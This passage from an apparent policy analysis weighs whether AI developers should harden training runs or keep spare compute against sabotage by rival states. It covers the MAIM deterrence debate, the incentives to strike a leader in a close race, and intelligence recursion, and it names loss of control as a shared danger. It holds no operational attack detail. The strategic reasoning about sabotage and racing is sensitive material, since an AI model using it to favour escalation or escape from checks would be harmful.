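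| Full-speed spare | 5% | 0% | 0% |

With a 90-day lead, even the half-speed spare beats hardening. With a 30-day lead, hardening is better than the half-speed spare but worse than the full-speed one. With a five-day lead, no spare in the table helps, because any successful attack delays the run by at least a week. A developer in a very close race should therefore put more into protection, unless it can restart within its lead.

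A rival's incentive to attack also depends on how far behind it is. A rival three weeks behind could take the lead by causing a month-long outage, so attacks are more likely in a close race, which is also when a slow recovery would hurt the owner most. A rival a year behind would gain little from the same attack. But a state with no prospect of catching up may care only about stopping the leader. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such states might even prefer war.

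An outage also loses more research when progress is faster. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a seven-day outage would lose research that now takes 70 days. They report that most projections of the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence range from months to years. If it took six months, the seven-day outage would take up 4% of that time and the 57-day delay nearly a third. Developers might therefore need faster recovery plans by then.

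Leads in AI may matter less than this suggests. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and noted that China could steal a model to stay close. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief argues that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting them to military use. If so, a developer's lead is worth less to its country, and a rival gains less from an attack that removes it.

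### Does resilience calm a rivalry or remove a brake?

The case for resilience comes mainly from researchers at RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse, conceal, harden and duplicate their AI infrastructure so that it is hard to knock out. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held during the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM would instead give both sides a constant reason to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress.

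Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict and keep an attack from disrupting progress. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever develops it first.

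The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect because a missile submarine that survives a first strike threatens the attacker only with retaliation, while a training run that survives sabotage goes on to produce the model the attacker feared. A rival who expects that model to be decisive sees a resilient run as more like a missile shield, which protects its owner while the owner gains the power to attack.

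The disagreement over resilience is largely about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects AI to progress in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single model letting one country dominate. A rival would then have little reason to risk war over one run, and resilience would make an attack even less attractive. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an intelligence recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, the ability to interrupt a run might be the last peaceful check on that recursion, and resilience would weaken it.

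Delaney therefore gives opposite advice depending on the aim. Those who want MAIM to work should put data centers in remote places and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and have milder options than missiles. Those who want the United States to race should harden data centers, invest in training across several sites and promise severe retaliation. Owners would find the first advice hard to follow, because weaker cybersecurity also lets in thieves and other criminals who have no interest in stability.

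Reducing the rival's fear might work better than either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use powerful AI against them, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models follow. Delaney doubts that such promises would bind a country that had already become dominant. Still, cooperation can become worthwhile in the formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) when it includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) also uses a mathematical model, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

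War could also begin for other reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish once that war had begun. The owner of a training run can't control this, but it can influence how its preparations look to outsiders. A second site with tens of thousands of idle chips could look like preparation for a larger run. Using chips that normally serve customers as spares costs less and gives a rival less cause for alarm.
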